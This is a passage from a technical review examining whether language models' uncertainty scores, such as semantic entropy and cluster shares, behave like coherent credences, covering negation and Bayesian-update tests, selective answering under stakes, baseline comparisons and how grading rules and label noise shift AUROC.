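The next-token method gave "no" as the more likely answer to both the statement and its negation in 196 of the 480 pairs. Qwen's two sets of numbers also err in opposite directions, so they can't both be its credences, and some of the incoherence must come from how the researchers obtained the numbers. *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them* predicts that a language model's probabilities for a claim and its negation will sum to less than 1, but here only the next-token probabilities did so on average.

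Jev's probabilities for the three labels of an item summed to 1.14 on average. Support theory, a psychological account of human judgement, predicts that people's probabilities also sum to more than 1 when they judge three or more possibilities that cover every case. If this kind of incoherence ruled out credences, it would rule them out for people too.

*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) uses the betting argument to measure incoherence as the largest profit a bettor could guarantee per unit staked, which is zero for coherent forecasts. A bettor would sell half a ticket on each statement to the system that assigns them 0.9 and 0.6, collect 0.75 and pay out 0.50, for a profit of 0.25.

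The researchers asked 15 models for the probabilities of 14 logically related events, such as a stock's return the next day falling within a certain range, with each question in a separate session. The guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 for OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, not far from the made-up system's 0.25. The models' Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216, although the more coherent models tended to be more accurate. Adding an irrelevant remark to the prompt, such as "I had coffee this morning, by the way", made GPT-OSS-120B significantly less coherent. This was not mainly random variation, because 95 per cent of its answers were identical across five repeats.

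When Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B about all 14 events at once, the guaranteed profit fell almost to zero. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found a similar difference with forecasting questions. They tested whether three models' probabilities summed to 1, were equal for equivalent descriptions, and were never higher for an event than for something it entails. When they asked related questions in separate chats, almost every model broke each of these rules in more than half of the cases. In a single chat, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke the rules in three of 30 cases, and Gemma 4 31B did so in one case.

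They conclude that the models can apply the probability rules but lack a persistent representation across chats. A person who sees that she has just said 0.7 can work out that the negation should get 0.3 without consulting her beliefs again. Answers from separate chats are therefore better evidence of a stable credence. They are also a closer comparison for semantic entropy, which draws each sample independently.

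### Coherence of the shares themselves

Researchers could test whether cluster shares are coherent under negation by asking "Is Canberra the capital of Australia?" and "Is it false that Canberra is the capital of Australia?" many times each, and checking whether the shares of "yes" sum to 1. They could test disjunction by also asking "Is the capital Canberra or Sydney?" The share of "yes" should equal the sum of the shares for the two cities asked about separately.

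Matta and colleagues tested shares by comparing two-step questions, such as "Where was the director of *Fight Club* born?", with easier versions, such as "Where was David Fincher born?" They argue that the leading answer's share should be at least as high for the easier version. It was lower for 31 per cent of the questions, although shares from the same model had an AUROC of 0.825 on another question set.

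However, this test can also flag coherent credences. Suppose someone is sure that Quentin Tarantino directed *Fight Club* and was born in Knoxville, so she has a high credence in Knoxville as the answer to the longer question. If she then learns that Fincher directed it and isn't sure where Fincher was born, her leading answer to the easier question will have a lower credence, even though she was mistaken about the director rather than incoherent. The 31 per cent figure therefore overstates the incoherence by an unknown amount.

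Rephrasing is a simpler test, because the same proposition should have the same credence under both wordings. Matta and colleagues paraphrased 1,500 factual questions and found that the leading answer's share changed by 0.163 on average. They attribute this to sampling separately for each wording, and chance explains much of it. If an answer's true share is 0.5 under both wordings, its shares in two batches of 16 samples will differ by 0.14 on average. A better test would also sample each wording twice and check whether the difference between wordings exceeds the difference between repeats. Li and colleagues did this for negation and found that Jev's violations were about five times its repeat noise.

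*Semantic Reformulation Entropy for Robust Hallucination Detection in QA Tasks* (2025) samples answers to several rephrasings of a question and clusters them together before computing the entropy. This may give a better detector, but the pooled shares can't be used to test coherence because they hide disagreement between wordings. If Canberra's share of the answers is 1.0 under one wording and 0.4 under another, pooling equal numbers of samples gives 0.7.

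If the shares are clearly incoherent, this could mean that the model's credences are incoherent or that it doesn't give each answer as often as its credence in that answer. Matta and colleagues call the assumption that it does "sampling faithfulness". *Are language models rational?* (2024) raises the more basic difficulty that coherence norms for credences only apply to language models if it makes sense to attribute credences to them. It adds that we should expect a model that accurately captures incoherent training data to have incoherent beliefs.

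### Response to evidence

A hallucination-detection AUROC can't show whether a model's answers change by the right amount when evidence is added to a question, because the evaluation never adds any.

To test this, researchers need the shares before and after the evidence, and the probability of the evidence on each answer. Suppose the prompt about Australia's capital now includes a visitor's remark that the city felt like a small town. The model gives this remark a probability of 0.3 if the capital is Canberra and 0.1 if it is Sydney or Melbourne. By Bayes' theorem, the new credences are proportional to the old credences times these probabilities:

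| Answer | Old share | Probability of the remark | Product | Required new share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.875 |
| Sydney | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.083 |
| Melbourne | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.042 |

Researchers would then sample new answers with the remark in the prompt. If Canberra's share stays near 0.7 or jumps to 1, the model isn't updating as conditional probability requires. A rise alone wouldn't show that the model is updating correctly, since the share would also rise in a model that doubled its confidence after every hint.

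*SePer* (2025) adds up the probability of the meaning clusters that match a reference answer. It measures how useful a retrieved passage is by how much this total changes when the passage is added to the prompt. A test of updating would also need the probability the model gives the passage, assuming each answer in turn.

Another test can be applied before the evidence arrives. A person's present credence should equal the average of her possible future credences, weighted by how likely she thinks each is. In the example, the remark has a total probability of 0.24 and would raise her credence in Canberra to 0.875, while its absence would lower it to about 0.645. The weighted average is 0.7, the credence she started with. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) describes a version of this condition, the martingale property, as necessary for Bayesian learning when the order of the data doesn't matter.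 It reports that earlier researchers found modern language models violated the property in controlled experiments with synthetic data.

*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov et al., 2025) directly compares the observed change in a model's log odds with the change that Bayes' theorem requires. In one example, the model predicts whether a speaker's favourite author is William Shakespeare or Jane Austen, before and after the speaker says that they prefer reading social observers. Bayes' theorem requires the log odds of Austen over Shakespeare to change by the logarithm of the remark's likelihood ratio, which is its probability from a speaker who prefers Austen divided by its probability from one who prefers Shakespeare.

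The tests covered models with up to about 15 billion parameters, trained only to predict text. Across the ten models with full reported results, the correlation between observed and required changes ranged from 0.48 to 0.74, and larger models generally did better. The changes went in the same direction 64 to 76 per cent of the time. But the slope of the observed changes against the required ones was only 0.30 to 0.48, where perfect updating would give 1. Llama 3.1 8B had a slope of 0.46. In the example about Australia's capital, the remark should raise the odds of Canberra over Sydney from 3.5 to 10.5, but a model with that slope would raise them only to about 5.8.

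Imran and colleagues don't know why the models update too little, but suspect it has to do with the evidence sentences being much less probable than the names. Errors in measuring the sentences' probabilities would also flatten the slope, so the models' true responses may be closer to the requirement. The researchers used the probabilities of strings rather than meaning clusters, which matters less for authors' names than for full sentences.

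Filbry and colleagues tested newer models on tasks including one where a model used experimental results to identify which of eight invented protein classes a sample belonged to. Without a reasoning mode, in which a model works through a problem before answering, the models' probabilities were far from the correct ones after a few experiments. With reasoning, three models came close to the exact answer. But the prompt supplied the starting probabilities and the formulas for the evidence, so the test shows that a model can calculate with Bayes' rule, much as a student can solve a textbook problem about someone else's beliefs.

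Their other task comes closer to the model's own credences. In a game of twenty questions about animals, Filbry and colleagues calculated the correct update from the model's judgements of how likely each reply was for each animal. With reasoning, Gemma 4 31B's probabilities were mostly consistent with these judgements for up to ten questions. Without reasoning, none of the five models tested stayed consistent for long.

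### Rejecting uncertain questions

Researchers test whether uncertainty scores help a system choose when to answer. One measure, AURAC, is the area under a curve that plots accuracy on the answered questions as the system rejects more of its most uncertain ones. A risk–coverage curve plots the error rate on the answered questions against the fraction answered. Both use only the order of the scores, so forecasters A and B, who rank the answers identically but assign them different probabilities, have the same curves.

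A system can also reject questions well without using any single model's credence. Till, Smeaton and colleagues (2025), in *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations*, pooled samples from several models before taking the semantic entropy. For teams of strong, similarly capable models, this raised the AUROC by 5.6 per cent and the AURAC by 5.4 per cent on average, compared with the median model on the team. This is useful for reducing wrong answers, but the pooled entropy doesn't measure what any one model believes.

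### Choices with stakes

A forecaster needs probabilities to decide when an answer is worth the risk. Suppose a right answer gains 1 point, a wrong answer loses 4, and declining to answer scores 0. If the probability of being right is $p$, the expected score for answering is

$$p-4(1-p)=5p-4$$

This is positive only if $p$ is above 0.8. The table applies this rule to the two batches of 50 answers that A and B forecast.

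| Batch | Right | Wrong | Points if answered | A's forecast | B's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 45 | 5 | +25 | 0.9: answer | 0.99: answer |
| Second | 30 | 20 | −50 | 0.6: decline | 0.95: answer |

A answers only the first batch and gains 25 points. B answers both and loses 25, even though the two have the same AUROC.

Testing different thresholds on labelled questions can repair B's decisions. The tests will show that B should answer only above, say, 0.97, and B then also gains 25 points. But B's numbers still aren't usable as probabilities, because we learn that 0.95 is too risky from the labels, not the forecasts.

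The repair also works only for the stakes it was tuned for. If a wrong answer loses 1 point instead of 4, answering is worthwhile whenever $p$ is above 0.5. A answers all 100 questions and gains 50 points without any new labels. B keeps its old threshold of 0.97, so it answers only the first batch and gains 40.

### When a tuned threshold misses its target

Phillips and colleagues tested thresholds on four small models. For each model and question set, they tuned a threshold on 150 questions and tested it on another 150. They picked the loosest threshold that kept the error rate on the tuning questions within a target, then measured the error rate on the test questions. Target calibration error (TCE) is the average gap between the two rates for targets from 5 to 30 per cent.

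For Gemma 3 4B on trivia questions, semantic entropy and a trained probe both had an AUROC of 0.752, but semantic entropy had a TCE of 0.215, compared with 0.074 for the probe. The estimate for semantic entropy is very uncertain, with a standard deviation of about 0.15 across resamples of the data, so the gap may be smaller than it looks.

The same probe gives a clearer contrast between subjects. Its AUROC was 0.755 on medical questions, almost the same as on trivia, but its TCE on the medical questions was 0.657. Gemma answered 56 per cent of the trivia questions correctly and only 17 per cent of the medical ones. Six of the seven scores that Phillips and colleagues tried had a TCE of exactly 0.657 on the medical questions, apparently because no threshold met any of the targets. TCE assigns the model's usual error rate to a system that answers nothing.

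A score can also have a high AUROC but fail on the answers that look safest. On biomedical questions, Ministral 8B's semantic entropy had the highest AUROC of the seven scores (0.811), yet when the researchers tuned the threshold to meet a strict error target, the actual error rate stayed well above it. They attribute this to consistent errors, where the model gives the same wrong answer in every sample. A threshold on entropy must accept or reject all unanimous answers together, so if a quarter of them are wrong, the error rate is about 25 per cent even at the strictest threshold that accepts any answers. Combining the entropy with the probe, which can rank unanimous answers, brought the error rates closer to the targets.

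### Choices made by the model

A credence should guide the choices of whoever has it, as the physicist's confidence in her brakes guides her driving. In these tests, however, a program outside the model decides which answers to withhold. Imran and colleagues acknowledge that the token probabilities they used may not be an accurate proxy for the beliefs that guide a model's actions, and the same doubt applies to cluster shares.

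To test this, researchers could tell the model the gain and the loss, let it answer or decline, and repeat the question with different losses. With a credence of 0.7 in Canberra and a gain of 1, the expected score from answering is positive as long as the loss is below 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. A model whose share is its credence should answer when the loss is 2 and decline when it is 3. If the answer's share is 0.9, the model should answer at any loss below 9.

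A model might also decline because its developers trained it to be cautious, or it might ignore the points altogether. Caution would lower the loss it accepts on every question, so whether the switching point rises with the share across questions matters more than where the model switches on any one question.

A model could pass this test and still be incoherent. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) distinguishes whether a model's stated beliefs match its actions from whether those beliefs obey the probability rules, and points out that a decision maker can truthfully hold beliefs that are not fully consistent. For example, if the system that gives 0.9 and 0.6 bought both of the bettor's tickets, its choices would match its stated probabilities, but it would lose 0.50 on every pair.

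## What a gain over token-level baselines shows

Papers on semantic entropy usually report its AUROC next to those of token-level baselines. In the 2024 tests by Farquhar and colleagues, semantic entropy's AUROC was on average 0.10 higher than naive entropy's. This may be because semantic entropy leaves out a model's uncertainty about how to word its answer, which would make it closer to a credence than naive entropy is. But the two methods also differ in other ways that could each explain some of the gain.

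| Possible source of the gain | Comparison that would isolate it |
|---|---|
| Grouping by meaning removes uncertainty about wording | The same samples counted by exact wording and by meaning, for short and long answers |
| Naive entropy is a weak baseline | Semantic entropy against the best token-level score |
| Another model's judgement adds information | The same samples clustered by several models, including the one that gave the answers |
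| Ten answers contain more information than one | Every method with the same number of answers |

### Uncertainty about wording

Entropy over strings is the sum of two parts. If $S$ is the string that a model produces and $C$ is its meaning cluster, then

$$H(S)=H(C)+\sum_c P(c)\,H(S\mid C=c)$$

$H(C)$ is the semantic entropy. The sum on the right is the wording entropy, the uncertainty about wording that remains once the meaning is fixed, averaged over the clusters. In the example about Australia's capital, the wording entropy is the 0.89 nats that came from the four ways of saying "Canberra". This is that answer's share, 0.7, times the entropy of its wordings, 1.277 nats.

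Removing the entropy that comes from wording improves the ranking if that entropy has little to do with whether an answer is right. Suppose a model answers one question correctly in all ten samples, using four wordings that split 4/3/2/1. Its samples for another question split 5/5 between two cities, with each city always worded the same way, and its graded answer is wrong. The entropy over strings is 1.28 for the first question and 0.69 for the second, so the right answer looks more doubtful. The semantic entropies are 0 and 0.69, which puts the two answers in the correct order.

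Farquhar and colleagues give a real case from Llama 2 Chat 70B. Asked which sector of construction covers refineries and power plants, the model named the industrial sector three times in three different sentences. Naive entropy wrongly flagged the answer as a likely confabulation, but semantic entropy did not. On the question about BSkyB's launch, semantic entropy made this error and naive entropy did not.

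If wording explains the gain, the gain should be larger for full sentences than for short phrases, which leave little room for variation. Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter (2024), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs*, tested both lengths, following the design of the 2024 tests. They used the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and Falcon Mamba 7B, on questions from TriviaQA, SVAMP and NQ-Open. They drew ten samples per question and graded a separate greedy answer, which is what a model produces if it takes the most probable token at every step. These are the AUROCs averaged over the six models, with Llama 3.1 70B as the judge for both lengths:

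| Score | Short phrases | Full sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Naive entropy, length-normalised | 0.705 | 0.563 |
| Discrete semantic entropy | 0.709 | 0.606 |
| Gain | 0.004 | 0.043 |

The gain is about ten times as large for sentences, as the wording explanation predicts. But it is less than half of the 0.10 from 2024, and only 0.049 among instruction-tuned models, the kind that Farquhar and colleagues used. The AUROC for sentences is also far lower, at 0.606 compared with their 0.79. The models, some of the question sets and the judge were different, so wording can account for some of the original gain, but these results don't show that it accounts for most of it.

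The comparison also changes two things at once, because discrete semantic entropy groups answers by meaning and, unlike naive entropy, doesn't use token probabilities. A cleaner test would compute both entropies from counts, as in the example about Australia's capital, so that they differ only in the grouping.

### Length normalisation

Naive entropy could also be a weak baseline because researchers usually compute it from length-normalised probabilities. Length normalisation replaces the product of a string's token probabilities with their geometric mean. The table shows its effect on invented answers, with each word counted as one token.

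| Answer | Token probabilities | String probability | Length-normalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Canberra" | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| "The capital of Australia is Canberra", unsure of the city | 0.95, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| The same sentence, unsure how to begin | 0.5, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.95 | 0.46 | 0.88 |

In the first two rows, the model is equally unsure of the city. After normalisation, the sentence looks much more certain than the single word, because the uncertain word is averaged with five easy ones. This can reverse a ranking. A one-word answer with a probability of 0.7 ranks above the sentence before normalisation (0.46) but below it afterwards (0.88). The last two rows have the same numbers in both columns, so normalisation also doesn't separate doubt about the city from doubt about the wording.

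Kuhn and colleagues say that normalising for length means assuming that uncertainty doesn't depend on length. They point out that this can be wrong for TriviaQA, where the reference answers are very short and a longer answer may well be less certain. In their tests, normalisation had a large effect on CoQA, which has some longer answers, and none on TriviaQA.

Aichberger and colleagues call length normalisation unfavourable, but their results don't support attributing the 2024 gain to a baseline weakened by it. Across all their tests, normalisation raised the average AUROC of naive entropy from 0.677 to 0.689 and that of semantic entropy from 0.690 to 0.703. For sentences, it made no difference to naive entropy, which scored about 0.56 either way. Their objection is to normalising the uncertainty score they propose, which is the probability of a single answer.

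### The likelihood of a single answer

This score is the negative log-probability of the greedy answer:

$$\text{G-NLL}=-\sum_{t}\ln\Big(\max_{y_t}P(y_t\mid y_{<t},x)\Big)$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at step $t$ and $y_{<t}$ is the answer so far. The sum is not divided by the answer's length. The greedy answer approximates the most probable string, which would take too long to find exactly. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Natural Language Generation* (2025) likewise describes the greedy answer as an efficient estimate that performs very well in practice.

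Aichberger and colleagues derive the score by changing the scoring rule. Suppose we draw an answer from the model's own distribution and penalize the model by the negative log of the probability it gave that answer. The average penalty is the entropy. If the penalty is instead 0 for the most probable answer and 1 for any other, the average is 1 minus the probability of the most probable answer. Applying each rule to strings and to meanings gives four scores. The numbers are for the model that answers "Paris" with a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1.

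| Penalty | Strings | Meaning clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Negative logarithm | Naive entropy: 0.94 | Semantic entropy: 0.33 |
| Zero or one | 1 − probability of the top string: 0.5 | 1 − share of the top cluster: 0.1 |

The bottom right cell is 1 minus the leading cluster's share, and that share is the natural candidate for a credence. Its token-level counterpart is the likelihood of a single answer. We would therefore learn more about credences by comparing the two measures in the bottom row than by comparing the two entropies, but Aichberger and colleagues leave a detailed study of the cluster version to future work.

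The zero-one penalty is only a weakly proper scoring rule. Reporting the true probabilities minimizes the average penalty, but so does any other forecast with the same top answer. Giving Canberra 0.51 results in the same penalty as giving it 0.99. The rule therefore justifies looking at the probability of the top answer, but not expecting that probability to be calibrated.

The greedy likelihood had an average AUROC of 0.721 over all the tests, compared with 0.707 for discrete semantic entropy and 0.689 for length-normalised naive entropy. The standard errors were about 0.003. It ranked first in 13 of 18 combinations of model, answer length and grading method. For sentences, it depended on the kind of model:

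| Score, full sentences | Base models | Instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Naive entropy, length-normalised | 0.562 | 0.564 |
| Discrete semantic entropy | 0.598 | 0.613 |
| Greedy likelihood | 0.637 | 0.597 |

On sentences from instruction-tuned models, the combination closest to the 2024 tests, semantic entropy leads the greedy likelihood by only 0.016. That is about a third of semantic entropy's lead over naive entropy, and it may not be a real difference, because each underlying figure has a standard error of about 0.01.

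The greedy likelihood does surprisingly well, given that it doesn't remove uncertainty about wording. In the Paris example, it uses a probability of 0.5, although the model gives the right city 0.9. It has the advantages that it describes the answer the researchers grade, whereas semantic entropy describes a separate set of samples, and that it involves no random sampling. Aichberger and colleagues ran simulations with a vocabulary of 20 tokens and answers of four tokens, so that they could compute the true values. Entropy estimates from a few samples varied widely, while greedy decoding usually came close to the true probability of the top string.

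They also derive how many samples are enough for a good estimate. If log-probabilities span 10 nats, their bound for estimating entropy to within 1 nat with 95 per cent probability is 185 samples. To find a string within 1 nat of the most probable one, six samples are enough if half of all samples are that probable. These are guarantees, so fewer samples may be enough in practice. The advantage of finding a high-probability string over estimating entropy depends on how concentrated the distribution is. If only one sample in a thousand falls within 1 nat of the top string, which is plausible for long sentences, the bound for finding one rises to about 3,000.

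### The model that groups the answers

In the 2024 tests, GPT-3.5 decided which of the tested model's answers meant the same thing, and it was more capable than some of the models tested. Its prompt included the question as well as the two answers being compared, so GPT-3.5's knowledge of the subject could affect which answers it matched. Some of the gain over naive entropy, which uses no second model, may therefore come from GPT-3.5.

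This matters more for credences than for detecting errors. Suppose a model is asked ten times who wrote *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn* and answers "Mark Twain" five times and "Samuel Clemens" five times. If the clustering model treats the names as the same man, it makes one cluster, and the entropy is 0. If not, it makes two clusters, and the entropy is 0.69. Which entropy correctly describes the answering model's beliefs depends on whether the answering model also treats the names as the same man. If it doesn't, the single cluster's share of 1.0 combines two credences that the answering model keeps separate.

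The rule for matching answers can matter as much as the model that applies it. For the biographies, Farquhar and colleagues replaced GPT-3.5 with DeBERTa and relaxed the rule, because DeBERTa missed some entailments. Two answers shared a cluster if at least one entailed the other and neither contradicted the other. Under this rule, "1998" and "1 October 1998" would count as the same answer. In the BSkyB example, one sample gave the year and two gave the full date, so the same three samples have a discrete semantic entropy of 0.64 under the strict rule and 0 under the relaxed one.

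Farquhar and colleagues chose GPT-3.5 for the short-answer tests because it agreed well with human raters and led to good detection. They chose DeBERTa for the biographies because it gave the highest AUROC on training data. Choosing the clustering model by AUROC is sensible for building a detector, but it favours the grouping that best separates right answers from wrong ones, which may not be the one that best matches how the answering model distinguishes the possibilities.

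*Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (Villani, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence of how much the grouping matters. It compares discrete semantic entropy with kernel language entropy, which uses graded similarities between answers instead of sorting them into clusters. For five of the models tested, the graded version's average AUROC was higher by 0.004 to 0.020. That is small compared with a gain of 0.10, but both methods still rely on an outside model to compare the answers.

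A direct test would have the answering model group its own samples. This is feasible, since Farquhar and colleagues list Llama 2 among the models that could judge entailment. If the gain remained, GPT-3.5's knowledge couldn't be the cause. Numerical answers offer another check, because grouping them takes little judgement. Pishehvar and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.871 on school maths problems, so a high score doesn't always need a capable clustering model. But this result doesn't show how much GPT-3.5 contributed for sentences about trivia or biology.

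### Ten answers or one

Semantic entropy and naive entropy both use ten samples, so the number of samples can't by itself explain semantic entropy's lead. Kuhn and colleagues found that the lead grows with the number of samples. They attribute this to extra samples often repeating a meaning in new words, which semantic entropy adds to an existing cluster but naive entropy treats as a new answer.

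They also tested a score that needs no second model and no token probabilities. It uses Rouge-L to measure the average word overlap between sampled answers and treats low overlap as a sign of uncertainty. Semantic entropy had a significantly higher AUROC on TriviaQA with the same samples. This suggests that comparing meanings has some value beyond comparing wording, although the gain still includes the clustering model's contribution.

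Some reported gains come from replacing the 2023 estimator, which gave every cluster equal weight. In *Semantically Diverse Language Generation for Uncertainty Estimation in Language Models*, Aichberger, Schweighofer and colleagues (2024) point out that equal weighting would be correct only if one could sample meanings directly, whereas a language model produces strings. They estimate each cluster's probability and then compute the entropy from those estimates, and report that this works better. They also search for likely answers with different meanings, because ten random samples can miss them.

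Token-level scores need only one answer, which makes an equal-sample comparison harder to set up. Villani and colleagues tested whether several samples and a clustering model give a better ranking than the probabilities the language model already computed while writing its answer. They used ten models and eight question sets, with 500 questions for each combination. At each step of an answer, they took the entropy of the distribution over the next token, then averaged these entropies over the answer. They call this average length-normalised entropy. It differs from naive entropy, which uses the probabilities of whole sampled strings. The table gives AUROCs for five of the models, averaged over the eight question sets.

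| Model | Average token entropy, one answer | Semantic entropy | Discrete semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 0.613 | 0.621 | 0.632 |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 0.631 | 0.640 | 0.641 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.630 | 0.619 | 0.648 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.660 | 0.637 | 0.655 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.674 | 0.578 | 0.624 |

On the two Llama 2 models, which Farquhar and colleagues also used, semantic entropy leads the token-level score by about 0.01. On GPT-4o mini, the token-level score beats semantic entropy on all eight question sets, by an average of 0.096, which is nearly as large as semantic entropy's original gain. The token-level score also beats the discrete version of semantic entropy on seven of the eight.

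One possible reason is that a more capable model gives the same answer more often, which creates ties in semantic entropy but not in token probabilities. This would fit Tan and colleagues' results on repeated errors, where the average token log-probability usually did better than semantic entropy. Villani and colleagues don't test this explanation.

Their figures need some caution. Average token entropy and perplexity have identical AUROCs to three decimals in all 40 results behind the table, although the paper defines them in terms of different probabilities. Perplexity is the reciprocal of an answer's length-normalised probability. Different measurements would hardly ever agree so exactly, so one is probably a rescaling of the other, and it isn't clear which quantity the column reports. Either way, it is a token-level score that needs only one answer. Also, GPT-4.1 nano graded the answers,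 and the AUROCs for semantic entropy are well below those from 2024, even on the same Llama 2 models.

The researchers mainly wanted to promote their own token-level score, which combines the average token entropy with the highest entropy at any step. Including the highest value should help with the dilution problem, since easy words can't lower it. But the score's median AUROC over all 80 combinations was 0.653, against 0.652 for the average alone. It beat semantic entropy in 72 per cent of the combinations, although the overall difference in rank wasn't statistically significant. The researchers used the same 500 questions to set up the score and to test it. The score's median AUROC was 0.669 on four commercial models, including three versions of GPT-4.1 from 2025, and 0.642 on the open-weight ones. Neither this comparison nor the one by Aichberger and colleagues includes any of the leading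 models of 2026.

### Which gains support the credence reading

Cluster shares can be better candidates for credences than string probabilities even without a gain in AUROC. If a model always splits each meaning evenly between two wordings, the probability of its top string is half the leading cluster's share on every question. The two scores therefore rank the questions identically and have the same AUROC. But if answers with a share of 0.9 are right 90 per cent of the time, the string probability of 0.45 is much too low. The average Brier score on those questions is 0.09 for the share and 0.29 for the string probability.

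Nor is a gain sufficient, because grouping by meaning can improve the ranking and still leave the shares badly calibrated.

A tie is also ambiguous when answers are short. If a model nearly always words its answer as the single word "Canberra", that string's probability is almost the same as the cluster's. The greedy likelihood and the cluster share then measure nearly the same thing, so a tie between them is no evidence against the credence reading. Full-sentence answers are more informative, because a meaning can be much more probable than any one wording of it. If the string probability still ranks these answers as well as the share does, the ranking gives no reason to prefer the share as a measure of belief.

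The best support for the credence reading would be a lower Brier score for the leading cluster's share than for the string probability on sentence-length answers, with neither fitted to labelled questions. The improvement should be largest on questions where the wording entropy is high, and it should persist when the answering model does its own grouping. If a gain appears only with a particular clustering model, or only against naive entropy, it shows only that semantic entropy is a better detector than that baseline. Most published gains are of this kind. The larger gain for sentences is the best sign that grouping by meaning removes something a credence shouldn't contain, but it is a gain in AUROC over a baseline that the likelihood of a single answer also beats.

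## How labels, answer length and sample size move the score

A 0.10 AUROC gap between semantic entropy and a weaker baseline depends on who or what graded the answers, how long the answers were and which questions the researchers sampled. Changing any of these can shrink or reverse the gap, so readers should check them before drawing conclusions about credences from it.

### Text overlap, judge models and people

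A text-overlap rule can mark a correct answer wrong just because it is long. The usual version of Rouge-L is the harmonic mean of the share of the answer's words that match the reference and the share of the reference's words that match the answer. If the reference is the single word "Canberra", an answer of $n$ words that includes it scores $2/(n+1)$. "Canberra" scores 1, but "The capital of Australia is Canberra" scores 2/7, or 0.29, just below the 0.3 threshold that Kuhn and colleagues used. The rule can also mark a wrong answer correct. If the reference is "1 October 1998", the answer "1 October 1989" matches two of its three words and scores 0.67.

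Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, compared seven common correctness rules with human judgement. Four raters checked each of 450 answers from Qwen2.5 7B. Judge models agreed best with the raters. Rouge-L agreed poorly at some thresholds, and the best threshold varied between question sets. A version of Rouge-L that checks only whether all the reference's words appear in the answer doesn't depend on length and agreed fairly well, but it would count "Canberra, Sydney or Melbourne" as correct when the reference is "Canberra".

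Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Progress*, had three people judge each of 200 answers that Mistral 7B gave to NQ-Open questions. The annotators agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.80, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The table shows how well Rouge-L, with a threshold of 0.3, and the judge model GPT-4o mini identified the answers that people considered wrong.

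| Rule | Flagged answers that were wrong | Wrong answers that the rule flagged | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge model | 74% | 96% | 0.72 |
| Rouge-L | 40% | 96% | 0.14 |

Rouge-L caught nearly every wrong answer, but 60 per cent of the answers it flagged as wrong were right. The researchers deliberately included many answers on which the two rules disagreed, so Rouge-L would probably do better on an ordinary sample. About a quarter of the answers the judge model flagged were right.

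Even a perfect judge can't make up for a bad reference answer. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, looked at the 15 TriviaQA questions on which their judge models disagreed most. Most of these questions had obvious faults. One asks what kodkods, margays, oncillas and caracals are, and the reference answer is "(Wild) at", apparently a garbled "wild cat". Another asks who became prime minister of Canada "in November last year" without giving the year. If a model answers "wild cats" ten times out of ten and a strict judge compares that with "(Wild) at", the correct answer looks like a repeated error.

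Ielanskyi and colleagues also found a fault in widely used code for two other overlap rules, Rouge-2 and BLEU. Rouge-2 compares runs of two words, and BLEU compares runs of up to four. The code returns zero if the answer or the reference is shorter than the rule's longest run, so the answer "Canberra" scores zero even when the reference is also "Canberra".

### Random label errors

Some labelling mistakes have nothing to do with the uncertainty score. Suppose a judge flips each label with probability $p$, whatever the answer. Ielanskyi and colleagues show that the measured AUROC is then

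$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{noisy}}=\text{AUROC}\times(1-2p)+p$$

The formula adds up three cases for a pair with one answer labelled wrong and one labelled right. With probability $(1-p)^2$, both labels are correct and the pair counts as it should. With probability $2p(1-p)$, exactly one label is mistaken, so the answers are really both right or both wrong and the pair adds 0.5 on average. With probability $p^2$, both labels are mistaken, so a correct ordering of the pair counts as an error.

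If the 2024 averages of 0.790 for semantic entropy and 0.691 for naive entropy were the true AUROCs, getting a tenth of the labels wrong would lower them to 0.732 and 0.653 and shrink the gap from 0.099 to 0.079. With the same share of wrong labels, a measured AUROC of 0.79 could come from a true one of 0.86.

The derivation assumes that the model gets half the questions right. Santilli and colleagues give a version without this assumption. If $a$ is the fraction of answers labelled right that really are right, and $b$ is the fraction of answers labelled wrong that really are wrong, their result simplifies to

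$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{noisy}}=\tfrac12+\left(\text{AUROC}-\tfrac12\right)(a+b-1)$$

The table applies this to the same two AUROCs, again with a tenth of the labels flipped at random.

| Model's accuracy | Answers labelled wrong that are wrong | 0.790 becomes | 0.691 becomes | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 0.732 | 0.653 | 0.079 |
| 80% | 69% | 0.693 | 0.627 | 0.066 |
| 95% | 32% | 0.592 | 0.560 | 0.031 |

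The same judge's mistakes distort the AUROC more when the model is more accurate. At 95 per cent accuracy, two thirds of the answers marked wrong are actually right, and no uncertainty score could tell them from the other right answers. A low AUROC for a strong model on easy questions may therefore reflect the judge's mistakes more than the model.

Random label errors shrink every score's distance from 0.5 by the same factor. This makes differences between methods harder to detect, but on average it doesn't change which method scores highest, as long as $a+b$ is greater than 1.

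### Labels that favour one method

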